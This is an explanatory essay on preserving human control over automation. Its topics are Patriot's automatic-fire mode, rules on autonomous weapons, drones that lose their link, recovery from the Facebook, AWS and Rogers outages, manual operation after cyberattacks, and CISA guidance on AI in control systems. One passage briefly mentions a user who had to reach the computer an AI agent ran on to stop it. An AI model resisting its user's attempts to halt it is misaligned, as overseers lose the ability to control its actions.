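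People have defaults too. A Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that didn't identify itself. If time was short and the right signal still hadn't come, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule would treat an aircraft's silence as a reason to fire, much as a weapon in automatic mode fires unless the crew intervenes.

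### When there is no time to ask

People usually defend automatic mode by saying that ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for anybody to approve each shot. Hawley largely accepts this. He thinks that many missiles arriving at once could overwhelm a crew that tried to handle them individually, and that operators can trust automation too little as well as too much. In his view, the Air Force's insistence on approving every shot after the second shootdown took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the delay would have done. A single missile that gets through can kill many people. In February 1991 a Scud that a Patriot battery failed to track killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia.

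This justifies automatic fire at missiles, but both victims in 2003 were aircraft. The Army later set different defaults for different targets. Brookings reports that under the Army's manual, crews can engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This is reasonable for ballistic missiles, since nine of the ten targets Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles in 2003 were real. But the computer still classifies the targets. It had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile when there was only interference, so both mistakes could still lead to automatic fire under the newer rule.

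Commanders can also make the slow decisions beforehand, as trading firms do when they set a hard limit. A commander with no time to approve each shot might approve a class of shots the night before. The order could be to fire at ballistic missiles heading for a particular airfield until dawn, and to hold fire in the corridor that returning aircraft use. A human still approves the shots, but the approval depends on an accurate forecast. In 2003 the Army had forecast heavy missile attacks, and it kept Patriot in automatic mode even after large numbers of coalition aircraft were flying.

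### Making the default safer

The tactical director's mistake was easy to make because "ready" meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in the other. Crews and their headquarters need to see which mode each battery is in, and what it will do next if they do nothing. The Army later added a "Weapon Safe" feature that deals with part of this problem, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators have to explicitly consent to an engagement, so nobody has to rely on the launchers' status to prevent firing. But waiting for consent brings back the delay that automatic mode was meant to avoid. Displaying each battery's mode also gives supervisors another indicator to watch, and it can get lost among the many they already have, as the important warning did among Citigroup's 711.

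Operators also need ways to influence an engagement without changing the mode of the whole system. Hawley calls these "decision leverage points", and says that Patriot's automatic mode has so few that it is mostly all or nothing. With more of these points, a crew could hold fire on one doubtful target, or protect one air corridor, while the rest of the missile defence kept running. But every extra control makes the system harder to learn and gives a nervous crew another way to spoil a correct engagement. Crews would therefore need more training, and Hawley found that the Army hadn't substantially lengthened training after 2003.

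Patriot crews can abort an interceptor in flight, which gives them a little more time to intervene. The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting, because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the engagement. Hawley considered this hindsight. An interceptor's flight is short, and people who have just fired at what they believe is a missile are unlikely to look for reasons to doubt it. An abort also needs a working link to the interceptor, and is a disaster if the target is real. It is worth having as a last resort, but it can't replace a check before launch.

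Permission to fire automatically could also expire after, say, 12 hours, and the system would then need approval to fire unless a commander renewed the permission. In the 11 days between the two shootdowns, commanders would have had to decide about 22 times whether missiles were still the main threat. Permission could run out during an attack, so the system would have to give plenty of warning and allow early renewal. Commanders might also treat renewal as a formality by the twenty-second time. They might take it more seriously if they had to enter how many missiles and how many friendly aircraft their batteries had encountered since the last renewal. An expiry date would also have kept the limit that Citigroup loosened in the pandemic from staying loose for two years without review.

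### The precedent of mines

Since 1907, international law has required some naval mines to expire. Hague Convention VIII bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines may stay live for much longer, but must become harmless if they break loose. The rule had large gaps, because countries that didn't yet have suitable mines promised only to convert theirs as soon as possible, and the convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it.

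A 1996 protocol sets limits on how long anti-personnel landmines that aircraft or artillery scatter can stay live. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 10% did fail to destroy themselves, the backup would have to disable 99% of those. Galaxy 15 came back under control because its battery happened to run down, whereas these mines must be designed with such a backup.

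A minefield that expires stops protecting the side that laid it, even if the war isn't over. Until it expires, it also puts civilians at risk. Most countries decided that expiry wasn't enough and joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether, though five European countries near Russia have since withdrawn.

### Rules and practice in December 2026

#### The American directive

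The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". By that definition, Patriot becomes an autonomous weapon when its crew switches it to automatic mode.

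The directive requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It doesn't ban the weapons or require a person to approve each shot. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that some weapons also need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and the exemption covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do.

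Some of the directive's design rules match the lessons of 2003. The interface has to clearly show the system's status. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, it has to stop or request further instructions, which is a form of expiring authority. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders can't easily tell how well these rules work.

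On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the order aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, worried that a rushed revision could cut back testing or limit operators' use of their own judgment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the latest version whose text is public dates from 2023.

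Congress may write part of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee put the phrase about appropriate human judgment into its draft defence bill for 2027. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't say what this judgment would look like. The phrase is as vague as "positive human control", which made so little difference with Patriot.

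The Pentagon is preparing to use far more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a single headquarters to run the military's scattered drone programmes, with initial operations due by 1 October 2027.

#### The UN talks

On 21 November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among those opposed, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Members instead asked a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and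 2028, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the draft text through the last night. The newsletter comes from an organisation that supports a treaty, but its account of the wording is specific. At about 2:00 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Autonomous weapons are still subject to the general laws of war, which Russia considers sufficient, but those laws don't specify what a weapon should do when nobody intervenes.

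#### Nuclear launch

Several governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement, though according to the available accounts, three officers carry out the last step of its Perimeter system.

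These are political commitments that outsiders can't verify. The person in charge of the decision may also have bad information. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a false warning could approve a launch for much the same reason that a Patriot crew fired at a Tornado. Nuclear ballistic missiles in service have no known way to be called back after launch, so the default and the quality of the approval matter even more than they do for Patriot.

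#### Drones that lose their link

In Ukraine, where both sides jam each other's radio signals, drones regularly lose contact with their pilots. A drone can then return home, land, continue towards a target its pilot already chose, or look for a target itself. The enemy can defeat a drone that returns or lands just by jamming it, but if the drone continues its mission, the pilot can't call it off when a civilian comes into view.

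Some Ukrainian drones can now finish an attack without a link to the pilot. The pilot marks a target on the video feed, and software steers the last part of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such autonomy could raise the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route.

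The Pentagon's 2012 directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle, if it lost communications, not select any target that an authorised person hadn't already selected. A drone that flies on to a tank its pilot has marked meets that requirement. There is less evidence of drones that would violate it. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. But the panel didn't establish that any drone had chosen a victim by itself, and the manufacturer said that a person has to select the target. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone can find and select its own targets, but this is one side's description of its enemy's weapon.

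A time limit would reduce the risk from either kind of drone. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that can continue for 20 seconds after losing its link travels about 550 metres. One that can continue for 20 minutes travels more than 30 kilometres and may reach places its pilot has never seen.

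## Keeping a separate way into a failed network

The people who run a computer network can cut themselves off from it by accident, because the commands for repairing a network usually travel over that same network. Summer Yue had a small version of this problem, since the messages from her phone went to the agent she wanted to stop. She regained control by reaching the computer it ran on. This was out-of-band access, a way of reaching a system that doesn't depend on the system itself.

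Ordinary reliability figures don't show this problem. Suppose a network works 99.9% of the time, and its operator has a repair tool that works only when the network does. The tool is also available 99.9% of the time, but never during an outage, when the operator needs it most. A cheap separate line that works only 95% of the time, but fails independently of the network, is a much better override, even though the tool would look more reliable in a test on an ordinary day.

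### Facebook disconnects itself

Facebook stores its users' posts and messages in large data centres. Its backbone, a network of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable, links these centres to each other and to smaller sites that connect to the rest of the internet. Staff manage the backbone with software that sends commands to its routers, which direct the traffic.

A phone also has to look up the numerical address for facebook.com before it can connect, using DNS, the internet's address book. Facebook runs its own DNS servers at the smaller sites, and these servers announce routes to themselves so that other networks can reach them. Without these announcements, nobody can look up facebook.com, even if every server is running.

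According to Facebook, a command meant to measure the backbone's available capacity on 4 October 2021 disconnected the whole backbone instead. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

The DNS servers then made the outage worse. Each one automatically withdraws its announcements if it can't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, because users can go through another, but this time every site lost contact at once and all the servers withdrew their announcements. Trading firms' automatic pauses had backfired in much the same way in the 2010 flash crash.

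Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and many of their tools for investigating outages had stopped working because they relied on DNS. The out-of-band connection was down too. Facebook didn't explain why, although other operators could have learned a lot from knowing what the two routes had in common.

The company had to send engineers to the data centres. Security measures made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers lost more time activating special access procedures. Krebs on Security (2021) relayed a New York Times reporter's account that employees' badges no longer opened Facebook buildings. Facebook's explanation doesn't mention badges, so it is unclear how much the badge failure contributed to the delay at the data centres.

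*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, describes the outage as observed at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites. Facebook's domain name stopped working for about five and a half hours, from about 15:50 to 21:20 UTC.

After restoring the backbone, Facebook's engineers still had to bring services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded their electrical systems or crashed the software again. The engineers avoided another large failure by drawing on their experience of "storm" drills, in which Facebook takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. But they had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone, so the drills hadn't prepared them for being locked out.

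Outside experts mostly criticised the command. In Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, the security researcher Fred Cohen said that "no single act should have this level of consequence". A limit on how much of the backbone one command can disconnect would have prevented this outage, but it wouldn't have given engineers a way into the network after a later outage, whatever the cause.

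### Amazon's empty address

In October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, could still reach a broken system, but the automation that normally maintained it could not repair it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* describes what happened to DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services use.

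DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which automation updates as machines come and go. A program called the Planner writes plans that list the machines behind each address. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate locations and put the plans into effect. Late on 19 October, two Enactors collided:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. Then it ran into unusual delays.
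2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region. Its check was now out of date, so it replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor, cleaning up, deleted plans that were much older than its own. One of these was the plan that the first Enactor had just applied.
5. The address now led nowhere, and because the plan in use no longer existed, none of the Enactors could apply another.

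Amazon ran three Enactors for reliability, but this fault could not have happened with only one. More copies would not have helped, since they would all have been stuck at the last step. People had to correct the record by hand.

| Pacific time | Event | Time since start |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address record becomes empty | 0 |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS problem | 50 minutes |
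| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes get key internal tools working | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new virtual machines normally | 14 hours 2 minutes |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends | 14 hours 32 minutes |

The third row describes a milder case of Facebook's problem. Engineers knew what was wrong after 50 minutes, but some of the tools they needed to fix it relied on the database that had failed.

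Most of the delay came after the repair. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers has to check in with each of them every few minutes, using DynamoDB. When the database returned, the software tried to catch up with all the servers at once. It worked so slowly that check-ins expired before it could finish, which created more work. Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers began limiting new requests and restarting some of the managing machines, and by 5:28 the software had caught up. A backlog of network settings then took until 10:36 to clear. Virtual machines running before the outage kept working throughout, but some customers' data warehouses didn't come back until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

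Amazon also had to turn off a safety mechanism during the recovery. Automatic health checks were testing new machines before their network settings had arrived, then removing working capacity when the tests failed. Engineers disabled the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which stopped the connection errors, and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m. Amazon has since promised to limit how much capacity these checks can remove at once. A similar limit at Facebook could have kept some DNS servers reachable.

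Afterwards Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the fault before turning them on again. Amazon calls such automation "crucial", but could evidently manage without it for a while. The loss of control was recoverable because Amazon could repair the system by hand and operate without the automation that had broken it.

Clean-up jobs can do a lot of damage quickly. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes one at Cloudflare that February. The job was meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses, but it treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks before engineers reversed the change, and the outage lasted six hours. Operators could set hard limits on such jobs, as trading firms do with orders. They could block a job from deleting anything in use, or require approval before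 it removes more than 1% of the total.

### Checking what the way back depends on

An operator can look for shared dependence before an outage by assuming that the system is completely dead and working out how anybody would repair it:

1. List everything the repair would need: power, a network connection, logins and tools, entry to the building, a way to reach the right people, and instructions.
2. Write down what supplies each item, then what that supplier needs, and so on.
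3. Strike out every source that relies on the failed system at any point along this chain.
4. See whether each item still has at least one source. If so, time how long the remaining route takes.

People need every item on the list, so one missing item can stop the repair. The check for Facebook would have looked roughly like the one below. The information about the phones comes from Popular Science's *What we know about why Facebook went down*, which also includes secondhand reports about the badges.

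| The repair needed | The outage disabled | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Nothing | The data centres' normal supply |
| Network | The backbone and the out-of-band connection | Working on the routers in person |
| Logins and tools | Many tools that relied on DNS | Direct access to the hardware, after extra security steps |
| Building entry | Some employees' badges, reportedly | Slow procedures for secure entry |
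| People | Company phones and internal messaging, reportedly | Personal phones, for colleagues who had the numbers |
| Instructions | Anything stored only on internal systems | Printed copies and engineers' memories |

The last row is a guess, because Facebook hasn't said where it kept its instructions. Going by the rest of the table, the only route left was to drive to a data centre and get past its security. Facebook could have timed this beforehand and decided whether several hours was acceptable. Some operators don't have even that route. Intelsat had no way to visit Galaxy 15, and a company that rents its computers from Amazon can't walk into Amazon's data centre and repair them.

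The Canadian telecoms company Rogers had gaps in several rows of the table when it lost its mobile and fixed networks together on 8 July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review, traces the outage to a filter that staff had deleted from some routers. The resulting flood of data crashed the network's core routers within minutes. Rogers managed its equipment over a network that relied on this core, and its staff used Rogers phones. Staff took just over two hours to reach the operations centre. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending rival companies' SIM cards to its sites so that staff there could talk to headquarters. Without the error logs, engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, and at first they concentrated on the wrong equipment. More than 12 million customers lost service, and full restoration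 took 26 hours.

Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases went well, an algorithm reduced the rating for this change to low, so staff could skip laboratory tests. But this change was different, so the earlier successes were poor evidence that it was safe. Similarly, an override that works on ordinary days gives poor evidence that it will work during an outage.

The check should also cover partial failures, which may not trigger a fallback designed for complete ones. Rogers's radio towers stayed on while the core was down, so many phones remained attached to them and didn't switch to another company's network for emergency calls. Amazon's customer support site could bypass the system that checked customers' accounts if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system returned invalid answers instead, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

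A dependency can keep causing lockouts after it has been found. Customers log in to Cloudflare's dashboard through Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool that checks whether a visitor is human. When Turnstile failed in June 2025, Cloudflare reported that customers couldn't log in with their passwords. It failed again in November and locked out customers who had no active session or access token for software, when they most needed to change their settings. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare promised to remove such circular dependencies or give people a quick way around them. An operator should repeat the check for dependencies after major changes, because a new login system can link two routes that used to be separate.

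### Another way in for attackers

A second route into a network can help intruders as well as engineers. Facebook's extensive measures to keep intruders out also slowed its own engineers. The company still thought better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident.

A rough calculation shows why this is reasonable. Communications of the ACM cites an estimate that the outage cost Facebook about $60 million, or roughly $11 million an hour. If a separate connection would have saved three hours, and such an outage happens once every ten years, the connection is worth about $3.3 million a year. If an attacker who got in through it could do $1 billion of damage, the connection would be worth having only if it raised the yearly chance of such an attack by less than a third of a percentage point. Upkeep costs would lower that limit further.

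If people could use the connection only to restore the last working settings, and this limited the damage an attacker could do to $100 million, the acceptable increase in risk would be ten times larger. Restoring old settings could still do harm, because it may bring back a weakness that the operator had fixed.

These figures leave out the harm to everyone else. Many people outside the United States use WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, for everyday messages, and Rogers's customers had trouble calling an ambulance. A company that counts only its own revenue will spend too little on ways to get back into its network. Long-run averages can also make that spending look unnecessary. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant who put availability at 99.95% over five years. That allows about 22 hours of downtime, but one outage of more than 14 hours can do much more harm than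 the same amount of downtime spread over many short outages.

Operators also have to decide whether to relax security before they know what caused an outage. A little over an hour after the Rogers outage began, the company's chief technology officer told his counterparts at Bell and Telus about it and warned them of possible cyberattacks. Engineers didn't find the real cause until that evening. As far as anyone knew that morning, opening emergency access might have let an attacker in. It is safer to decide in advance who can use an emergency route and what it lets them do, and to have it alert several people whenever someone uses it.

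Cloudflare had restricted emergency access so tightly that it hindered repairs. The company protects its own systems with its own security products, so a failure of those products can lock out the staff who have to fix them. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which gave access to a limited set of tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had given staff backup authorisation methods for 18 key services, and more than 200 people had practised in a drill that April. More people can now respond to an outage, but attackers also have more accounts to try to steal.

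Separating the management network from the one that carries customers' traffic can sometimes improve security. Xona Partners point out that a separate network is easier to protect because customers and their software normally can't reach it. Rogers has since built one, and for some locations it buys backup connections from other companies. Rogers told the regulator in July 2025 that it had carried out everything Xona recommended, according to a later letter listed in the CRTC's *General Information*. This is Rogers's own assessment, and a real outage would test the changes more rigorously.

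A router can undo some bad changes without anyone logging in. An engineer can set it to return to its previous settings unless somebody confirms the new ones within, say, ten minutes. If the change cuts the engineer off, nobody can confirm it, so the router undoes it. This gives an attacker no extra login to steal. Rogers hadn't configured this on the routers involved, though Xona Partners were unsure whether it would have helped on the ones where the fault began. The router will also keep a bad change if an engineer confirms it before its effects appear.

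## Keeping power and industrial systems able to run by hand

Amazon could switch off the automation that caused its 2025 outage because staff could manage without it for a while. An aluminium smelter's operator has much less freedom, because the smelter's potlines, long rows of cells full of molten metal, need power and attention around the clock. If the power stays off for more than a few hours, the metal starts to solidify, and a restart can take months. The operator can switch off the control system only if people or simpler machines can then tend the cells.

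Some processes also stay dangerous after they stop. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6% of its full-power heat just after shutdown, so its operator has to keep cooling it long afterwards.

### How much has to keep going

An operator can prepare for a safe shutdown, for reduced service or for full manual operation. They differ a lot in cost.

| Fallback | What people can do without the automation | When it is enough |
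|---|---|---|
| Safe shutdown | Bring the process to rest and keep it there | Nobody urgently needs the output before the repair is finished |
| Reduced service | Run the essential parts or supply the most urgent users | Other users can wait or do without |
| Full manual operation | Do nearly all the usual work | Users need nearly everything, and the repair may take longer than they can wait |

A car factory can usually shut down, while a water company has to keep at least some pumps running. Whichever level the operator chooses, two conditions have to hold:

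time to start the fallback < time to harm

time the fallback can last > time to restore the automation

Suppose a town's reservoir holds 12 hours of water and crews need four hours to get the pumps going by hand. The crews can start the pumps before the water runs out, but if they are exhausted after three days and rebuilding the control system takes three weeks, they can't keep the pumps running long enough. The water company might do better to run half the pumps from the start, with half the crew resting, and ask people not to water their gardens.

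Reduced service works best when everyone knows in advance whose supply will be cut. A German scheme that began in 2013 paid large factories to stand ready to cut their electricity use when the grid was in trouble. Grid operators sought 3,000 megawatts of such cuts, half available within seconds and the rest within 15 minutes. *Grid-related ancillary services*, an account by Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), put the cost at roughly €1 to €2 a year for an average household.

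### Ukraine's power distributors, 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at a Ukrainian power company, and staff saw the cursors on their screens move and open circuit breakers at substations. According to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an American government alert, the staff could watch, but their own keyboards and mice no longer worked. The attackers hit three regional distributors within half an hour, opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers.

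The attackers also tried to stop the companies from switching the power back on. They changed passwords, erased computers and, at one company, disabled the internal phone system. At some substations they corrupted the devices that carry commands from the control room to the breakers. Not even the manufacturer could repair the devices, so the companies had to replace them.

The distributors took their control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations to work the equipment by hand. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says that this restored power within six hours. More than two months later, the companies were still running the substations manually because they couldn't operate the breakers remotely. The loss of remote control was recoverable, and the companies had time to repair it because manual operation kept the power on.

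Manual operation takes many more people for two months than for one evening. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take about 210 people working 40-hour weeks. Crews that drive from site to site need fewer people but respond more slowly to the next fault.

None of the companies had planned for an attacker turning their control systems against them. ICS-CERT, which based its account on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations, credits the quick recovery to their experience of manual operation. It warns that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation, and recommends that companies plan for a control system that is actively working against safe operation. People then can't trust the readings on their screens, so they need gauges on the equipment itself. They also need another way to talk to each other.

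The case is good evidence that a local distributor can run by hand, but it doesn't show that a whole country's grid could. In their *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the training company SANS and E-ISAC, the information-sharing centre of North America's grid reliability body, rate the outage as low in impact on a national scale. The task also suited manual work, since a breaker closed by hand normally stays closed. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that utilities rehearse cutting off remote access and separating their control systems from other networks, and that they be able to run the grid in separate islands if some equipment will take a long time to replace.

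### Norsk Hydro's plants, 2019

Early on 19 March 2019, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro discovered that ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, was spreading through its computers. Staff shut down the network and servers to contain it. Production lines stopped at some of Hydro's 170 plants, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), a feature for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. Hydro refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

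Hydro couldn't send everybody home in the meantime. Its spokesman Halvor Molland told Briggs that an uncontrolled loss of power to heavy machinery could cause severe accidents and sudden stoppages could release pollution. PropertyCasualty360's *Norsk Hydro ransomware attack is severe but all too common* (2019) reports that the potlines switched to manual mode. Hydro said that four of its five business areas produced close to their normal output, though with a lot of extra labour. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, had the worst disruption and the largest losses.

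Hydro relied on its office network for orders, though mostly not for running its machines. Without customer lists and order books, a plant could run for a while, but workers soon wouldn't know what to make. Staff searched wastepaper baskets for printouts with customers' details. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes a plant where staff bought up a local shop's printers and paper, and salespeople put on safety gear to carry printed orders to the machines. In Britain, technical staff drew plans with pencils and rulers, then sent them to customers by fax or WhatsApp, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber attack*.

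A plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium carried on more or less as usual after the ransomware attack because its sales manager, who distrusted the computer system, printed out all the orders every Monday and kept them in a ring binder. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* reports this from an interview with Hydro's managers. Hydro's power stations also escaped the attack, because Norwegian emergency rules required their systems to be separate from the company network.

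Some machines had become so automated that, in Molland's words, "nobody in the workforce had experience of running them manually". Retired employees came back to help, which nobody had planned for. Molland didn't go as far as newspapers that said pensioners had saved the company, but he thought Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made sense to put some manual controls back. Like the pharmacists at the hospital with the automated dispensary, the retirees had learned the work before it was automated, and a company can't count on such people being alive, fit and willing when it needs them.

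Most of the group worked without its usual computers for six to eight weeks. Hydro put the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time, while Briggs puts it at nearly $71 million. Both figures cover the whole attack, including rebuilding the computers, so they don't show how much the manual work itself cost or saved.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Manual work can't replace automation that has to respond within seconds. An electricity grid has to balance supply and demand continuously, and the frequency of its alternating current shows whether they match. In Europe the frequency is 50 hertz when they do. It rises when there is too much power and falls when there is too little.

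Under German rules from 2005 and 2006, small generators, including rooftop solar panels, had to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was sensible when there were few of them, because each one that switched off reduced the surplus of power that had raised the frequency. But by 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, roughly 70% of it on the low-voltage network that the rules covered. If a fault left the grid with a surplus of 3 gigawatts on a sunny day and 9 gigawatts of solar power then disconnected, the surplus would become a shortage of 6 gigawatts, while the European grid's reserve could cover a sudden loss of only 3 gigawatts.

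BMWi gives 9 gigawatts as the capacity at risk, equal to 9 to 13 large power stations. In 2012, Döring, a consultant at Ecofys, which helped study the problem, put the worst case at about 14 gigawatts. The scenario was plausible, because the frequency in Germany had reached 50.2 hertz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again when part of the European grid failed in 2006.

#### How the setting became entrenched

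Changing a setting on an inverter, which connects solar panels to the grid, usually meant updating its software or adjusting a few values. But VDE FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by grid operators and the solar industry, found that in most cases someone would have to visit the site. Remote maintenance was often possible only for systems well above 100 kilowatts. The study counted about 315,000 systems that needed refitting and estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or about €200 to €560 each. Installers could refit 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, so the work would take about three years.

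The cost was small compared with the damage from a European blackout, but nobody had a good reason to pay it alone. The average system on the list had a capacity of about 29 kilowatts, so the grid would not noticeably change whether its owner kept the old setting or replaced it. Grid operators were responsible for keeping the grid stable but didn't own the inverters. Until the study, it also wasn't clear that existing systems had to change. Meanwhile, installers kept adding new ones with the same setting, which made the eventual repair bigger.

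Reversing it took several steps:

1. Germany first dealt with new systems. From April 2011 their owners could choose a gentler setting, and from January 2012 they had to use it.
2. Engineers worked out what to do with each type of inverter. The best option was to reduce output gradually as the frequency rose. Otherwise, different types could switch off at different frequencies, so that they wouldn't all go at once.
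3. In July 2012 a new ordinance made the local network companies responsible for refitting older systems. Owners had to cooperate or risk losing the guaranteed price for their electricity.
4. The network companies recovered the cost through network charges and a levy on electricity bills, so owners didn't have to pay.
5. Installers then visited the sites.

By then Döring put the number of systems at about 400,000. Retrofitting them at 11,000 a month would have taken just over 36 months, but the ordinance allowed only 29, until the end of 2014. In August of that year, pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that the work was about half done by this count. One group of some 90,000 medium-sized systems had missed its May deadline because so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to coordinate. All the cost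 figures date from before the visits began, so the final cost may have differed.

Systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt, so most family homes didn't need a visit. The exemption made sense because Germany only needed to reduce the power that could be lost at once to an amount the reserve could replace.

The entrenched loss of control ended when the government required the problem to be fixed and created a way to pay for it. Even then, it took years to change a value that had been set in a moment on each inverter, at the factory or during installation. Wind, biomass and other plants had a similar fault. According to BMWi, plants with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts would shut down if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, when the grid was already short of power. In December 2014 the government approved a second refit, of about 21,000 plants.

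Remote updates would avoid most of the site visits, but would also let an intruder or a manufacturer change thousands of inverters at once. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*, Germany's federal cybersecurity office has warned that a recent solar law could expose the power supply to Chinese interference, since many inverters come from China. A safer design would let remote commands adjust an inverter only within fixed limits, and would prevent any command from turning off its gradual response to high grid frequency. European rules have required this response since 2018, and it has sometimes helped steady the grid.

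### Current guidance on AI in control systems

Nine security agencies from seven countries published advice on this subject in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment, such as power stations, dams and water treatment works. CISA is the American cybersecurity agency, and its partners come from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as well as the United States. Several of their recommendations concern the ability to do without the AI:

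- Before adopting AI, operators should check whether an established technology would do the job.
- Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.
- Operators should set thresholds in advance for switching back, for example when the AI's output falls below a safety or performance limit.
- They should limit how far AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop.
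- Contracts should let the operator, and not the supplier, switch AI features off. Operators should also ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection.
- Operators should keep a list of every AI component and of everything that relies on it, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies think that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They prefer designs in which the control network sends data to the AI but the AI has no standing connection back. A predictive maintenance tool could then recommend replacing a pump but could not shut it down. The agencies also want staff to be able to check the AI against separate instruments or their own senses, for example by touching a bearing to feel whether it is hot.

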